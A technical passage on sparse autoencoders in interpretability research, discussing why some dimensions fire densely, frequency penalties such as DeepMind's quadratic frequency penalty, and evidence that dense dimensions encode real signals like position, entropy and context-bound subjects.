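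Penalties of this type can still differ in how much overuse they produce. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper that introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, found more dimensions firing on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK codes than in Gated ones. A Gated autoencoder decides separately whether a dimension fires and how strongly, and its training penalizes how strongly dimensions fire rather than how many fire. The dense dimensions were still few, making up under 0.06% of a code with about 131,000 dimensions, or fewer than 80.

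### Penalties on each dimension across inputs

A penalty can discourage overuse if it depends on how often each dimension fires across many inputs. Suppose it has the form $\sum_j g(\hat p_j)$, where $\hat p_j$ is the measured firing frequency of dimension $j$. With an L0 penalty, $g$ is linear, so only the sum of the frequencies matters. If $g$ curves upwards instead, the penalty for a given mean frequency is smallest when the frequencies are equal, and it grows as they spread out.

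Andrew Ng's lecture notes on sparse autoencoders, which predate the work on language models, use a penalty of this form. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The designer chooses a target $\rho$, such as 0.05, and each dimension adds

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \hat p_j) = \rho\log\frac{\rho}{\hat p_j} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat p_j}.$$

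With natural logarithms and a target of 0.05, the penalty is 0 at a frequency of 0.05, about 0.09 at 0.2 and 2.65 at 0.95. The total penalty for the eight dimensions of code A is 0.75. For code B it is 2.74, nearly all of it from dimension 1.

Ng's dimensions output values between 0 and 1 and are rarely exactly zero, so his $\hat p_j$ is the average output rather than the share of inputs on which a dimension fires. The two are equal only if every output is 0 or 1. A dimension that outputs 0.05 on every input meets a target of 0.05 without being sparse.

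The KL penalty also discourages rare dimensions. A dimension for an uncommon concept that fires at a frequency of 0.001 gets a penalty of 0.15, which is more than the penalty for one that fires on a fifth of all inputs. The target would also have to shrink as codes get wider. If all 131,072 dimensions of a wide code met a target of 0.05, about 6,550 would fire on an average input. For an L0 of 50, the target would have to be about 0.0004.

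Some designers penalise low frequencies to prevent dead dimensions. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* describes a loss term for dimensions whose frequency falls below a threshold. On GPT-2 small, this term combined with a smooth approximation to L0 produced fewer dead dimensions, a lower L0 and lower reconstruction error than a standard L1 penalty.

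### The quadratic frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues wanted to suppress high frequencies and leave low ones alone. They kept the L0 penalty and added a term proportional to the mean squared frequency, with a new setting, the frequency scale, at which the penalty passes from roughly linear to roughly quadratic. If $\nu$ is the frequency at which the two terms are equal, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat p_j + \frac{\hat p_j^{\,2}}{\nu}\right).$$

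With $\nu = 0.1$, a dimension that fires on 0.4% of tokens contributes 4% more to the penalty than it would under L0 alone, and one that fires on half of all tokens contributes six times as much as it would under L0 alone. The penalty for one more firing rises even more steeply with frequency. It is proportional to the derivative, $\lambda(1 + 2\hat p_j/\nu)$, which is $1.08\lambda$ at a frequency of 0.004, $3\lambda$ at 0.1, $11\lambda$ at 0.5 and $20\lambda$ at 0.95. A dense dimension can still survive, but each firing must reduce the reconstruction error by much more than under L0 alone.

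For the two eight-dimension codes, with $\lambda = 1$, the penalties are as follows.

| Penalty | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| KL, target 0.05 | 0.75 | 2.74 |
| Sum of squared frequencies | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Quadratic frequency penalty, $\nu = 0.1$ | 4.80 | 11.23 |

The sum of squared frequencies would be a simpler penalty, with no frequency scale to choose, and it also separates the two codes. Smith and colleagues rejected it because it removes both ends of the frequency histogram. The reason follows from the identity

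$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat p_j^{\,2} = n\left(\bar p^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\right).$$

At a fixed mean frequency, minimising the left-hand side minimises the variance, which pulls every dimension's frequency towards the mean. Rare dimensions fire more often because the derivative, $2\lambda\hat p_j$, is close to zero when $\hat p_j$ is. The penalty for another firing is ten thousand times smaller for a dimension that fires on one token in 100,000 than for one that fires on 10% of tokens, so the rarer dimension starts firing on inputs where it barely helps. This is bad for a code of concepts, because a dimension for Hebrew script should fire far less often than one for commas. The L0 term in the quadratic frequency penalty prevents this by keeping the penalty for every firing at $\lambda$ or more.

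The penalty also needs a reasonably large batch. In a batch of one input, each $\hat p_j$ is either 0 or 1, so $\hat p_j^{\,2} = \hat p_j$ and the formula reduces to an L0 penalty multiplied by $1 + 1/\nu$. In a batch of $B$ independent inputs, the expected value of $\hat p_j^{\,2}$ is $p_j^2 + p_j(1-p_j)/B$. The second term acts almost like an extra L0 penalty, but with 4,096 inputs and $\nu = 0.1$ it adds at most about 0.24% to the L0 term.

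### Gradients through a step function

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. This makes it hard to train with any penalty that counts firings. A JumpReLU dimension fires when its encoder score exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_j$. A tiny change in $\theta_j$ usually doesn't change which inputs in the batch make the dimension fire, so the derivative of $\hat p_j$ with respect to $\theta_j$ is zero almost everywhere.

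Smith and colleagues used the same workaround as *Jumping Ahead*, a straight-through estimator, which replaces the useless derivative with an approximation. In its simplest form, it counts the inputs whose scores lie within a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold. If there are $c_j$ of them, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial \hat p_j}{\partial \theta_j} \approx -\frac{c_j}{B\varepsilon}.$$

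This estimates how fast the frequency would fall on a very large sample if the threshold rose. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a later set of autoencoders from DeepMind, used batches of 4,096 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If eight scores in a batch fell inside the window, the estimate would be about −1.95, so raising the threshold by 0.001 would lower the dimension's frequency by roughly 0.002.

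By the chain rule, the gradient of the quadratic frequency penalty with respect to the threshold is

$$-\lambda\left(1+\frac{2\hat p_j}{\nu}\right)\frac{c_j}{B\varepsilon}.$$

Without the bracket, this is the gradient of the ordinary L0 penalty. The bracket makes the upward push on the threshold 11 times stronger for a dimension that fires on half the batch, again with $\nu = 0.1$.

In the DeepMind experiments, the estimator supplied gradients only to the thresholds. The penalty therefore directly raises the threshold of a dense dimension, which silences its weakest firings. The encoder and decoder directions change only in response to reconstruction error. Anthropic's January 2025 method instead lets the estimator's gradients reach every parameter.

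### The DeepMind experiment

To test the penalty, Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 dimensions on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a nine-billion-parameter Google model trained to follow instructions. They used instruction-tuning text and tried two values of the frequency scale. For comparison, they trained standard JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders at a range of L0 values.

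The penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency dimensions. The rest of the frequency histogram kept its shape, though more closely at one of the two scales than the other. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same L0, as expected from a loss that no longer targets L0 alone, but it still compared favourably with that of TopK and Gated autoencoders.

Gated and TopK codes had a slightly higher uniform average of interpretability scores than the JumpReLU variants at a given sparsity. When the scores were weighted by activation frequency, the penalised codes tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU, although Gated codes appeared best at low L0.

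For nearly all of the autoencoders, the weighted interpretability score fell as L0 rose, which fits the idea that sparser codes have dimensions that are easier to interpret. In the penalised codes, however, the score began to rise again beyond a certain L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this and did not investigate it. Part of the reason may be that dense dimensions score poorly and carry large weights, so suppressing them removes one cause of the decline at high L0. However, this would explain a flatter curve more easily than a rising one.

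Within a single code, dimensions that fired more often tended to be less interpretable. This held for both standard and penalised JumpReLU codes at every sparsity level. But the penalised codes still contained some frequent dimensions that were interpretable, so high frequency is not by itself a sign of a bad dimension.

The experiment supports part of the case against the training objective. Changing only the penalty removed most dense dimensions and made reconstruction slightly worse, so an autoencoder of this width can rebuild the activations well without them. But the information they carried may have moved into other dimensions, and the histograms cannot show whether it became easier to read there.

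### Splitting

Smith and colleagues say the penalty may merely split a frequent, uninterpretable dimension into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable. They add that the same could be happening in Gated autoencoders.

The formula does create this incentive. If $m$ dimensions with the same decoder direction equally divide the firings of one dimension, each has a frequency of $p/m$. Their combined L0 is still $p$, and the reconstruction need not change, but the squared term falls from $p^2/\nu$ to $p^2/(m\nu)$. In the earlier example of a dimension at 0.6 split into three at 0.2, the penalty falls from 4.2 to 1.8 when $\nu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$.

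The earlier pair of dimensions, each with a frequency of 0.65, shows why this matters for concept degeneracy. One merges ten independent concepts that each occur in 10% of inputs, and the other represents a single common concept. Suppose training replaces the merged dimension with ten dimensions, one per concept, and splits the single-concept dimension into ten fragments that share its firings equally.

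| Change | L0 before | L0 after | Frequency penalty before | Frequency penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ten merged concepts | 0.65 | 1.00 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Fragment one common concept | 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

Under L0 alone, separating the merged concepts increases the penalty, because several of them can be present on the same input and each then needs its own dimension to fire. Under the quadratic frequency penalty, separating them lowers the penalty, but breaking up the dimension that was already well grounded lowers it even more. Reconstruction error may favour the useful change, since ten separate directions can describe ten concepts better than one can, while fragments with identical directions do not improve reconstruction. The frequency penalty itself depends only on how often dimensions fire, so it does not favour the useful change.

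If an uninterpretable dimension split into fragments with the same interpretability score, the frequency-weighted average would not change, because the fragments' frequencies would add up to the original one. The average tended to improve over standard JumpReLU, which is some evidence against this simplest kind of splitting. Either the fragments were easier to explain or other dimensions took over the firings. But a fragment may be easier to explain simply because it fires in a narrower range of contexts, like the separate dimensions for "the" and for possessives that had nearly the same effect on Pythia-160M.

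### Dense subspaces and the choice of objective

A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that dense dimensions might correctly describe part of the model. A language model could use a small set of directions on nearly every token and encode meaning in the position along them. Dimensions that represent these directions would fire often and look uninterpretable when examined one at a time. Splitting them would then take the code further from the model's own features, even if interpretability scores improved.

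To represent a signal that is positive on half of all tokens and negative on the other half, an autoencoder needs two dimensions with opposite decoder directions, because code values cannot be negative. Each dimension has a frequency of 0.5. Together they add 1 to L0 and 6 to the frequency penalty at $\nu = 0.1$. Replacing them with ten dimensions that each have a frequency of 0.1 leaves L0 unchanged and lowers the penalty to 2, but a reader would then have to combine ten dimensions to recover the signal's value.

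*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, gives this objection empirical support. Most of the high-frequency dimensions it examined came in pairs with opposite directions that never fired together. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points also found much the same subspace of high-frequency directions, though not the same individual dimensions. One would expect this result if the model really had a dense subspace and each autoencoder learned different directions within it.

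DeepMind's researchers agreed in their replies that such a failure was plausible. They described the penalty as an idea others might find useful and did not claim it was better than standard training. They had already suggested in their original write-up that some frequent dimensions may be faulty and others legitimate, in which case a good loss would have to target only the faulty ones.

The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc. The standard sparsity loss at least relates to the description length of the activations, but there is no comparable principled reason why the spread of frequencies should matter. The reply was that machine learning has a long history of ad hoc training methods that work surprisingly well, as long as the evaluation measures what people care about. A further comment expressed agreement with this, but doubt that automated interpretability scores meet that condition.

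The appeal to description length is stronger than the exchange made it seem. Suppose someone records which dimensions fired by listing their numbers. With eight dimensions, each number takes 3 bits, so codes A and B both need 4.8 bits per input on average. A more efficient record uses fewer bits for predictable events. If it treats the dimensions separately, the average length is the sum over dimensions of

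$$-p_j\log_2 p_j - (1-p_j)\log_2(1-p_j),$$

which gives 5.8 bits for code A and 3.4 for code B. Measured this way, the shorter description comes from the code with the overused dimension. The frequency penalty pushes in the opposite direction, towards firings that are less predictable and so tell a reader more. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the goal is a compact description of the activations or a code whose individual firings are informative.

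Practical tests could help settle the matter, but Smith and colleagues did not test the penalised codes on tasks such as steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a dimension's direction to its activations, or probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a property. They also did not combine the penalty with other recent changes to training. The timing partly explains this, because *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the longer post that contains the frequency work, announced that the team was moving away from basic research on SAEs. One reason was that classifiers built on SAE dimensions had done worse than ordinary linear classifiers at detecting harmful requests. Those tests did not include the frequency-penalised codes.

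### Adoption in Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 language models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the first collection, had used reconstruction error and a plain L0 penalty. For the second, McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain penalty with one that keeps the number of active dimensions near a target $L^\star$:

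$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\left(\|z(x)\|_0 - L^\star\right)^2.$$

Here $\|z(x)\|_0$ is the number of dimensions active on input $x$. They call this a quadratic L0 penalty, which is easy to confuse with the quadratic frequency penalty. It squares a count from a single input, so it does not penalize overuse. With a target of 1.6 and $\lambda = 1$, code A and code B both have an average penalty of 0.30, because they activate the same number of dimensions on each input.

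A secondary penalty on high-frequency dimensions protects against overuse. McDougall and colleagues describe it only in words, without a formula. They present it as a modification of the earlier DeepMind method, which used the frequency penalty in place of the ordinary sparsity penalty rather than alongside it. An aggressive version eliminated every dimension with a frequency above 10%, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens before they removed special tokens.

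*Gemma Scope 2* also combined the penalty with Matryoshka training, which the earlier experiment had not tried. The method trains the first few dimensions to reconstruct the activations on their own, and does the same for successively longer runs of dimensions, up to the full code. This encourages the early dimensions to cover common patterns, and they did fire significantly more often than later ones. The Matryoshka loss therefore works against the frequency penalty in the early dimensions.

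In tests on Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues again found that dimensions that fired more often were slightly less interpretable. They did not compare autoencoders that differed only in whether they used the frequency penalty, so their results do not isolate its effect. A successful release with no dimensions at frequencies above 10% would show that the penalty works at scale, but it would not settle the questions about splitting and dense subspaces.

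Other developers still use the simpler objective. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a collection for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, uses JumpReLU with squared reconstruction error and a plain L0 penalty.

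## The view that dense dimensions carry real signals

Sun and colleagues object to penalties on dense dimensions, such as the quadratic frequency penalty, because they think an accurate code needs some dense dimensions. For example, to predict a full stop, a language model must track how far into the sentence it is, and this matters at almost every token. If the model stores this information along a fixed direction, an autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well will use that direction almost all the time.

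### Removing the dense directions and retraining

To find out whether dense dimensions come from the training procedure or from the activations themselves, Sun and colleagues removed the directions that the dense dimensions used and then trained again. They began with a TopK autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last of the model's 26 layers, and picked out its dense dimensions. The directions of these dimensions span a subspace, which contains every vector that one can build by adding multiples of them. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, then

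$$x' = x - UU^{\top}x$$

is the activation vector with that subspace removed. They trained a new autoencoder on $x'$ in place of $x$.

The new autoencoder formed very few dense dimensions, which suggests that they depend on the data and not just on training. As a control, Sun and colleagues instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense dimensions, and the autoencoder trained on those activations still had many dense ones. Both results held at widths of 16,384 and 32,768. The number of dense dimensions settled within about 100,000 training steps and then stayed level, so longer training did not remove them.

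The experiment counts against the idea that dense dimensions are just training noise. It is weaker evidence for choosing among the three accounts of overuse, because all of them predict the same result. If the training objective is the cause, a dimension becomes dense because its direction reduces the reconstruction error on most inputs, and removing that direction also removes the benefit of firing. If a dense dimension merges many rare concepts, those concepts lie in the subspace and are removed with it. The control also matched only the number of dimensions removed, not the amount of variance, and dense directions probably carry more variance than sparse ones. The experiment does establish that the activations use one particular subspace on a large share of tokens.

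### Opposite pairs

To measure how closely dense dimensions pair up with opposites, Sun and colleagues gave each dimension $i$ an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j),$$

where $e_i$ is the dimension's row of the encoder matrix and $d_i$ is its column of the decoder matrix. If some other dimension has a cosine similarity of −0.96 with it in the encoder and −0.97 in the decoder, the score is at least 0.93. Two nearly identical dimensions would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked that the scores close to 1 came only from opposite ones. Most dimensions with a frequency above 0.3 scored over 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK and JumpReLU codes, and in GPT-2 as well as Gemma.

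Since code values cannot be negative, a signal $s$ that takes both signs along a direction $v$ has to be split between two dimensions:

$$s\,v = \max(s, 0)\,v + \max(-s, 0)\,(-v).$$

Only one of the two fires at a time.

The autoencoder could instead move its offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the lowest value of the signal and use one dimension to represent the distance from it. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, works out which solution is better when training penalises the sum of the code's values. Take a signal that is equally often −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With the offset at −2, a single dimension has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2. With the offset at 0, a pair has combined values of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2, so the pair incurs a smaller penalty. Each dimension in the pair also fires less often, with a frequency of 0.4 compared with 0.8 for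 the single dimension.

When reconstruction is nearly perfect, the best offset is the median, because it minimises the average distance to the data. At most half of the inputs lie on either side of the median, so neither dimension in a pair fires more than half of the time. This fits the range of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues give for dense dimensions. If the signal is at its lowest value on more than half of all inputs, the median is that lowest value and one dimension is enough. Dorrell also proved that an optimal code for data along a single line never needs more than two dimensions, even if the data include an unusual cluster of very high values.

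However, Dorrell's argument depends on which penalty is used. In the five-value example, the pair and the single dimension both have an L0 of 0.8, so an L0 penalty favours neither. Something else must favour pairs in the TopK and JumpReLU codes, perhaps that training tends to start with the offset near the centre of the data.

Pairing makes the control in the retraining experiment stricter than it looks. A hundred dense dimensions in 50 opposite pairs span only 50 directions, while a hundred sparse dimensions can span 100. The control may therefore have removed more directions than the main experiment, and dense dimensions still formed. But pairing does not show that a signal is meaningful, because any variation in both directions along a line will produce a pair, even if nobody can interpret it.

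### What the dense dimensions represent

Sun and colleagues then tried to work out what the dense dimensions of Gemma 2 2B stand for, using automated tests to sort them into classes. They used the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders, one for each layer, with about 16,000 dimensions each.

| Class | Test | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in size |
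| Context-binding | Steering towards each dimension of an opposite pair, with a language model as judge | Over 75% of changed verdicts go the intended way |
| Entropy regulation | Share of the encoder vector that lies in the ten directions with the least effect on token scores | Above 0.2 |
| First letter of the next token | Initial letters of the 100 tokens whose scores the dimension raises or lowers most | At least 90% the same |
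| Part of speech | How well a word's being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing | AUC above 0.75 |
| First principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variation | Above 0.75 |

To study position, the researchers used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and measured how far each activation vector extends along the dimension's direction, whether or not the dimension fired. Dimensions that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph dimensions did not respond to newlines that the researchers inserted only for formatting, which suggests that they track real paragraph breaks rather than newlines.

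The entropy dimensions are harder to recognise because they match no pattern in the text. Entropy measures how widely a prediction is spread over different tokens, and a model can adjust it using directions that barely affect the score of any possible next token. This works because the model rescales the activation vector before a final matrix converts it into scores. Suppose a vector has a component of 3 along directions that affect the scores and 4 along one that does not. Its length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the first component to 0.6. Without the second component, the first would be 1, the scores would differ more, and the prediction would be more confident.

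At layer 25, only 0.4% of all dimensions passed the test for idle directions, but three-quarters of those were dense, and these dense ones made up 40% of the layer's dense dimensions. When Sun and colleagues removed one opposite pair from the activations, the entropy of the predictions fell. It fell much less when they held the rescaling factor fixed, as expected if the pair works through rescaling. This is causal evidence that a dense dimension can have a function even when its firings look meaningless. The evidence doesn't extend to the whole class, because removing some of its other dimensions hardly changed the entropy.

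The letter dimensions, such as the earlier one for T, make up another 20% of the dense dimensions at layer 25. They concern the token the model is about to predict rather than the current one. Each letter has several dimensions of varying breadth. One for C fires on 14% of tokens, while another for words starting with "Cu" fires on 0.6%. Only 21 of the 114 letter dimensions at this layer are dense, so density here reflects how broad a category is rather than a different kind of signal.

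The evidence for the part-of-speech class is weaker, because the relationship is clear but has many exceptions. Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts whether many dense dimensions in early layers fire on it with an AUC of about 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. An AUC of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the tokens on which a dimension fires belong to these four classes, and that 80% of the tokens on which it is silent do not.

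Dimensions are assigned to the principal-component class by their direction, which does not establish what they mean. One pair of dimensions pointing in opposite directions consistently reconstructs most of the first component, but Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret it. Changing the autoencoder's width or L0 neither removed such dimensions nor added many more.

### Dimensions whose meaning depends on the text

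Context-binding dimensions, such as dimension 7541, which fired on casinos and healthcare, are the most relevant to concept degeneracy. They occur in the middle layers and fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. In a pair of opposite dimensions, the active one often switches when the text changes subject. In layer 13, for example, dimension 15275 fired on children's mental health in one text, while its opposite, 11449, fired on mentions of a podcast. In another text, 15275 fired on promotions at a restaurant chain and 11449 on financial measures.

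Sun and colleagues first asked a language model to explain dense dimensions from five examples at a time. For dimension 7541, examples from a single text led to specific explanations, such as mentions of a particular band, while examples from different texts led to vague ones, such as lists of related items. This alone proves little, because a few examples from one text will share a topic whatever the dimension means.

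The steering test that they applied to this dimension and others had four steps:

1. Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a text and recorded the phrases on which each dimension of a pair fired for five or more tokens in a row.
2. They let the model continue the text normally. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether the continuation was more like the phrases of one dimension or the other, or whether it was unclear.
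3. They had the model continue the same text again, this time removing the pair's component from the activations and adding the direction of one dimension at twice its earlier strength in that text.
4. The judge assessed the new continuation, and they counted how often a changed verdict had moved towards the chosen dimension.

For the pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in verdict went the intended way. If steering had no effect, about half would have done so by chance. The dimensions therefore influence the subject of the continuation, at least for the pairs that did well on this test.

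Dimensions other than 7541 were also hard for the judge to match with examples from other texts. For the pair 2291 and 13295 in layer 12, 2.8% of cases were unclear with examples from the same text and 76% with examples from other texts. Across all 11 pairs that Sun and colleagues compared in this way, the share of unclear cases ranged from 2% to 5% with examples from the same text and from 53% to 80% with examples from other texts.

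One explanation is that the model uses these directions as slots that hold different subjects in different texts. At the start of a text, one end of a direction might come to stand for casinos and the other for the search for a buyer, and later layers would then read the direction to identify the current subject. Another explanation is that each dimension has a single fixed meaning too abstract to recognise from examples, such as "the main subject rather than a side remark". Steering towards the main subject would bring up casinos in one text and healthcare in another. In either case, examples from other texts would not help the judge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

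One could separate the two explanations by testing whether a rule can predict which subject each dimension will follow in a new text. Such a rule should exist if the meaning is abstract but fixed. If the model assigns subjects to dimensions arbitrarily, no rule will work until one has seen some of the firings. It would also help to run the steering test on sparse dimensions with well-known meanings, to see how many verdicts become unclear when the examples come from elsewhere. The comparison used the 11 pairs on which steering had worked best, so they may not be typical.

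If the slot explanation is right, these dimensions meet the definition of concept degeneracy even though they represent the model correctly. Suppose a dimension fires on 20% of tokens in every text, and in one text out of a thousand those are exactly the tokens about casinos. Its F1 for casinos is 1 within that text, but over the whole collection its precision is 0.001 and its F1 is 0.002, so it would fail a test against a fixed list of concepts. A reader who also has the text can work out what the dimension stands for, as with a pronoun. Splitting it into separate dimensions for casinos, healthcare and a thousand other subjects would improve the F1 but hide that the model uses one direction for all of them.

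### Position in a vision model

Dense dimensions with a plain meaning also occur in vision models. *Into the Rabbit Hull* examined a 32,000-dimension autoencoder for DINOv2, a model that divides an image into small patches and computes an activation vector for each. On average, only eight dimensions are active per patch. The three dimensions that fired across the entire dataset encode whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. They fired more weakly than most other dimensions.

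These dimensions are better grounded than most of the dense ones in Gemma, because anyone can check where a patch lies. They are dense because every image has a left side, a right side and a bottom. The signal can also be found without the autoencoder. Linear classifiers could decode a patch's position from the activations up to the middle layers, and near the end of the model the position information was confined to a two-dimensional subspace. *Into the Rabbit Hull* compares the result to a mixture of sparse and low-rank structure, in which a few signals are always present and the rest are selective.

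How often a dimension fires depends on whether we count by image or by patch, just as it does with passages and tokens. A dimension for the left side of the image can fire in every image without firing on every patch.

### From a dense subspace to single dimensions

Three plainly labelled dimensions in DINOv2 and several classes in Gemma show that some dense dimensions carry real signals, but not that most do. Sun and colleagues say they explained less than half of the dense dimensions, and they chose the cutoffs for their classes partly for illustration. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse features, but they could not tell these apart from dense features of the model.

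Even when the subspace is real, the individual dimensions within it may not be. In *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, only the subspace was stable across training runs, perhaps because sparsity does little to fix the directions of dense signals. Suppose the activations contain two signals, $a$ and $b$, along perpendicular directions. An autoencoder could learn those directions, or it could learn two others, each rotated by 45 degrees, with the values

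$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly. If $a$ and $b$ are rare and seldom occur together, the rotated version is worse, because a token that contains only $a$ makes two dimensions fire instead of one. But if $a$ and $b$ are present on every token, two dimensions fire in both versions, so L0 is the same. Training can then settle on either one, depending on its starting point.

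If $a$ is the position in a sentence and $b$ is the model's uncertainty, each rotated dimension mixes the two and would seem uninterpretable, even though both signals have a clear meaning. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility, and it may be why their sentence and paragraph classes overlap. Because of this mixing, interpretability scores for single dimensions can understate how much of a dense subspace is meaningful.

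Activations can also carry a signal that the model does not use. An encoder scores a dimension by the dot product $w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$, so a long activation vector gets a high score even if it points only roughly in the direction of $w$. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue that standard autoencoders therefore use up dimensions on detecting the length of $x$, which the model discards when it rescales its activations. They replaced the dot product with a learned blend of cosine similarity and length. When the blend was learned separately for each dimension, none gave length more than half the weight. At the same reconstruction quality, far more dimensions matched concepts that people recognise, although the advantage did not hold for every task or layer.

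This is consistent with the finding on entropy, because the entropy dimensions work by changing the proportions of a vector's components, and rescaling discards only the vector's overall length. But it shows that reconstruction alone is weak evidence that a dense dimension matters to the model. Sun and colleagues provided stronger evidence by changing the activations and measuring the effect, but only for some of the classes.

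### Separating the mean and the main direction

If some signals are dense by nature, an autoencoder could represent them separately and keep the sparse code for the rest:

$$\hat{x} = b + Ua + W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $U$ has a few columns, and the entries of $a$ can be positive or negative and can be active on every input. Only $z$ has to be sparse. This is a general form of the designs that Sun and colleagues suggest, which set aside capacity for dense subspaces, though they did not build one.

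The simplest step is centring, which sets $b$ to the mean $\mu$ of the activations. Without it, an encoder row $w$ gives every input the score

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu),$$

plus its own offset. If activations cluster tightly around a mean that is far from zero, the first term can swamp the second. Suppose $w \cdot (x-\mu)$ typically varies by about 1. A dimension with $w \cdot \mu = 5$ will fire on practically every input, and one with $w \cdot \mu = -5$ will practically never fire. A large mean can therefore cause both overuse and death, unless training corrects the offsets.

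*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* tested the second effect. Centring cut the share of dimensions that were dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, a model of proteins, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. It also produced more dimensions with a single meaning in ESM3 and in DINOv3, a later version of DINOv2. In ESM3, the centred autoencoder recovered more biological concepts than an uncentred one four times as wide. These results support centring, but they do not show how much overuse it prevents, because they concern dead dimensions and the quality of the remaining ones. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that dense dimensions were unusually similar to the autoencoder's offset vector, which hints at a connection between centring and overuse.

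Centring removes a constant, but activations can also vary greatly along one direction. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, on certain tokens. These values caused the first principal component to account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan (2026) examined in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Autoencoders trained from different starting points reconstructed this component from different sets of dimensions.

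As a result, the dimensions that seemed most important were the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked dimensions by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. They counted a dimension as reproduced if another training run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In five models where the first component dominated, only 5% to 11% of the top 50 dimensions reappeared in another run, compared with 47% to 63% of all dimensions.

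Their remedy, which they call bypass, corresponds to a dense part with one column. They subtract the first principal component from each centred activation vector, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top dimensions that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Errors in reconstructing the remaining activations also fell, by 0.8% to 33.9% across all the models. Bypass carries one extra number per token, so Delisle and Tan also tried it with 63 active dimensions instead of 64. It kept at least 68% of the improvement in the four models they checked.

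But the first component is not the same as Sun and colleagues' dense subspace. A direction can account for most of the variance because a few tokens have enormous values along it, even if most tokens hardly use it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dimensions that reconstructed the first component fired almost only on the special token at the start of a text, so they were far from dense. Bypass also made little difference in Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Sun and colleagues found their classes. The share of top dimensions that reappeared rose from an already high 87% to 93.5%, while interpretability scores for the top dimensions fell.

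How much dense dimensions vary between training runs also depends on how the autoencoder is trained. A TopK autoencoder can reconstruct a single line from many partly aligned directions whose other components cancel, because its loss doesn't penalize large activations. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the sum of the activations, the share of reproducible top dimensions in GPT-2 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 hardly changed. This agrees with Dorrell's result that one or two dimensions are enough to represent a line under such a penalty. The model's dense subspace may therefore be only part of the reason dense dimensions differ between runs.

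### Blocks of dimensions

A single extra direction cannot hold every dense signal, and some signals need more than one dimension. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the code's dimensions into small blocks and keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values in the block. Any number of dimensions in a kept block can be active, with positive or negative values, so sparsity applies only to the number of blocks used.

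Suppose the activations represent a concept such as the time of day as a circle, with inputs spread evenly around it. A standard code can represent the circle exactly with four directions, in two opposite pairs, and each direction fires on half of the inputs. If only one dimension can fire at once, the code has to place many directions around the circle and use the one nearest to each input. With 30 directions, each fires on about 3% of inputs, and the reconstruction error is still up to 10% of the circle's radius. A penalty on high firing frequencies favours the 30 directions over the four. A block of two signed dimensions represents the circle exactly and as a single unit.

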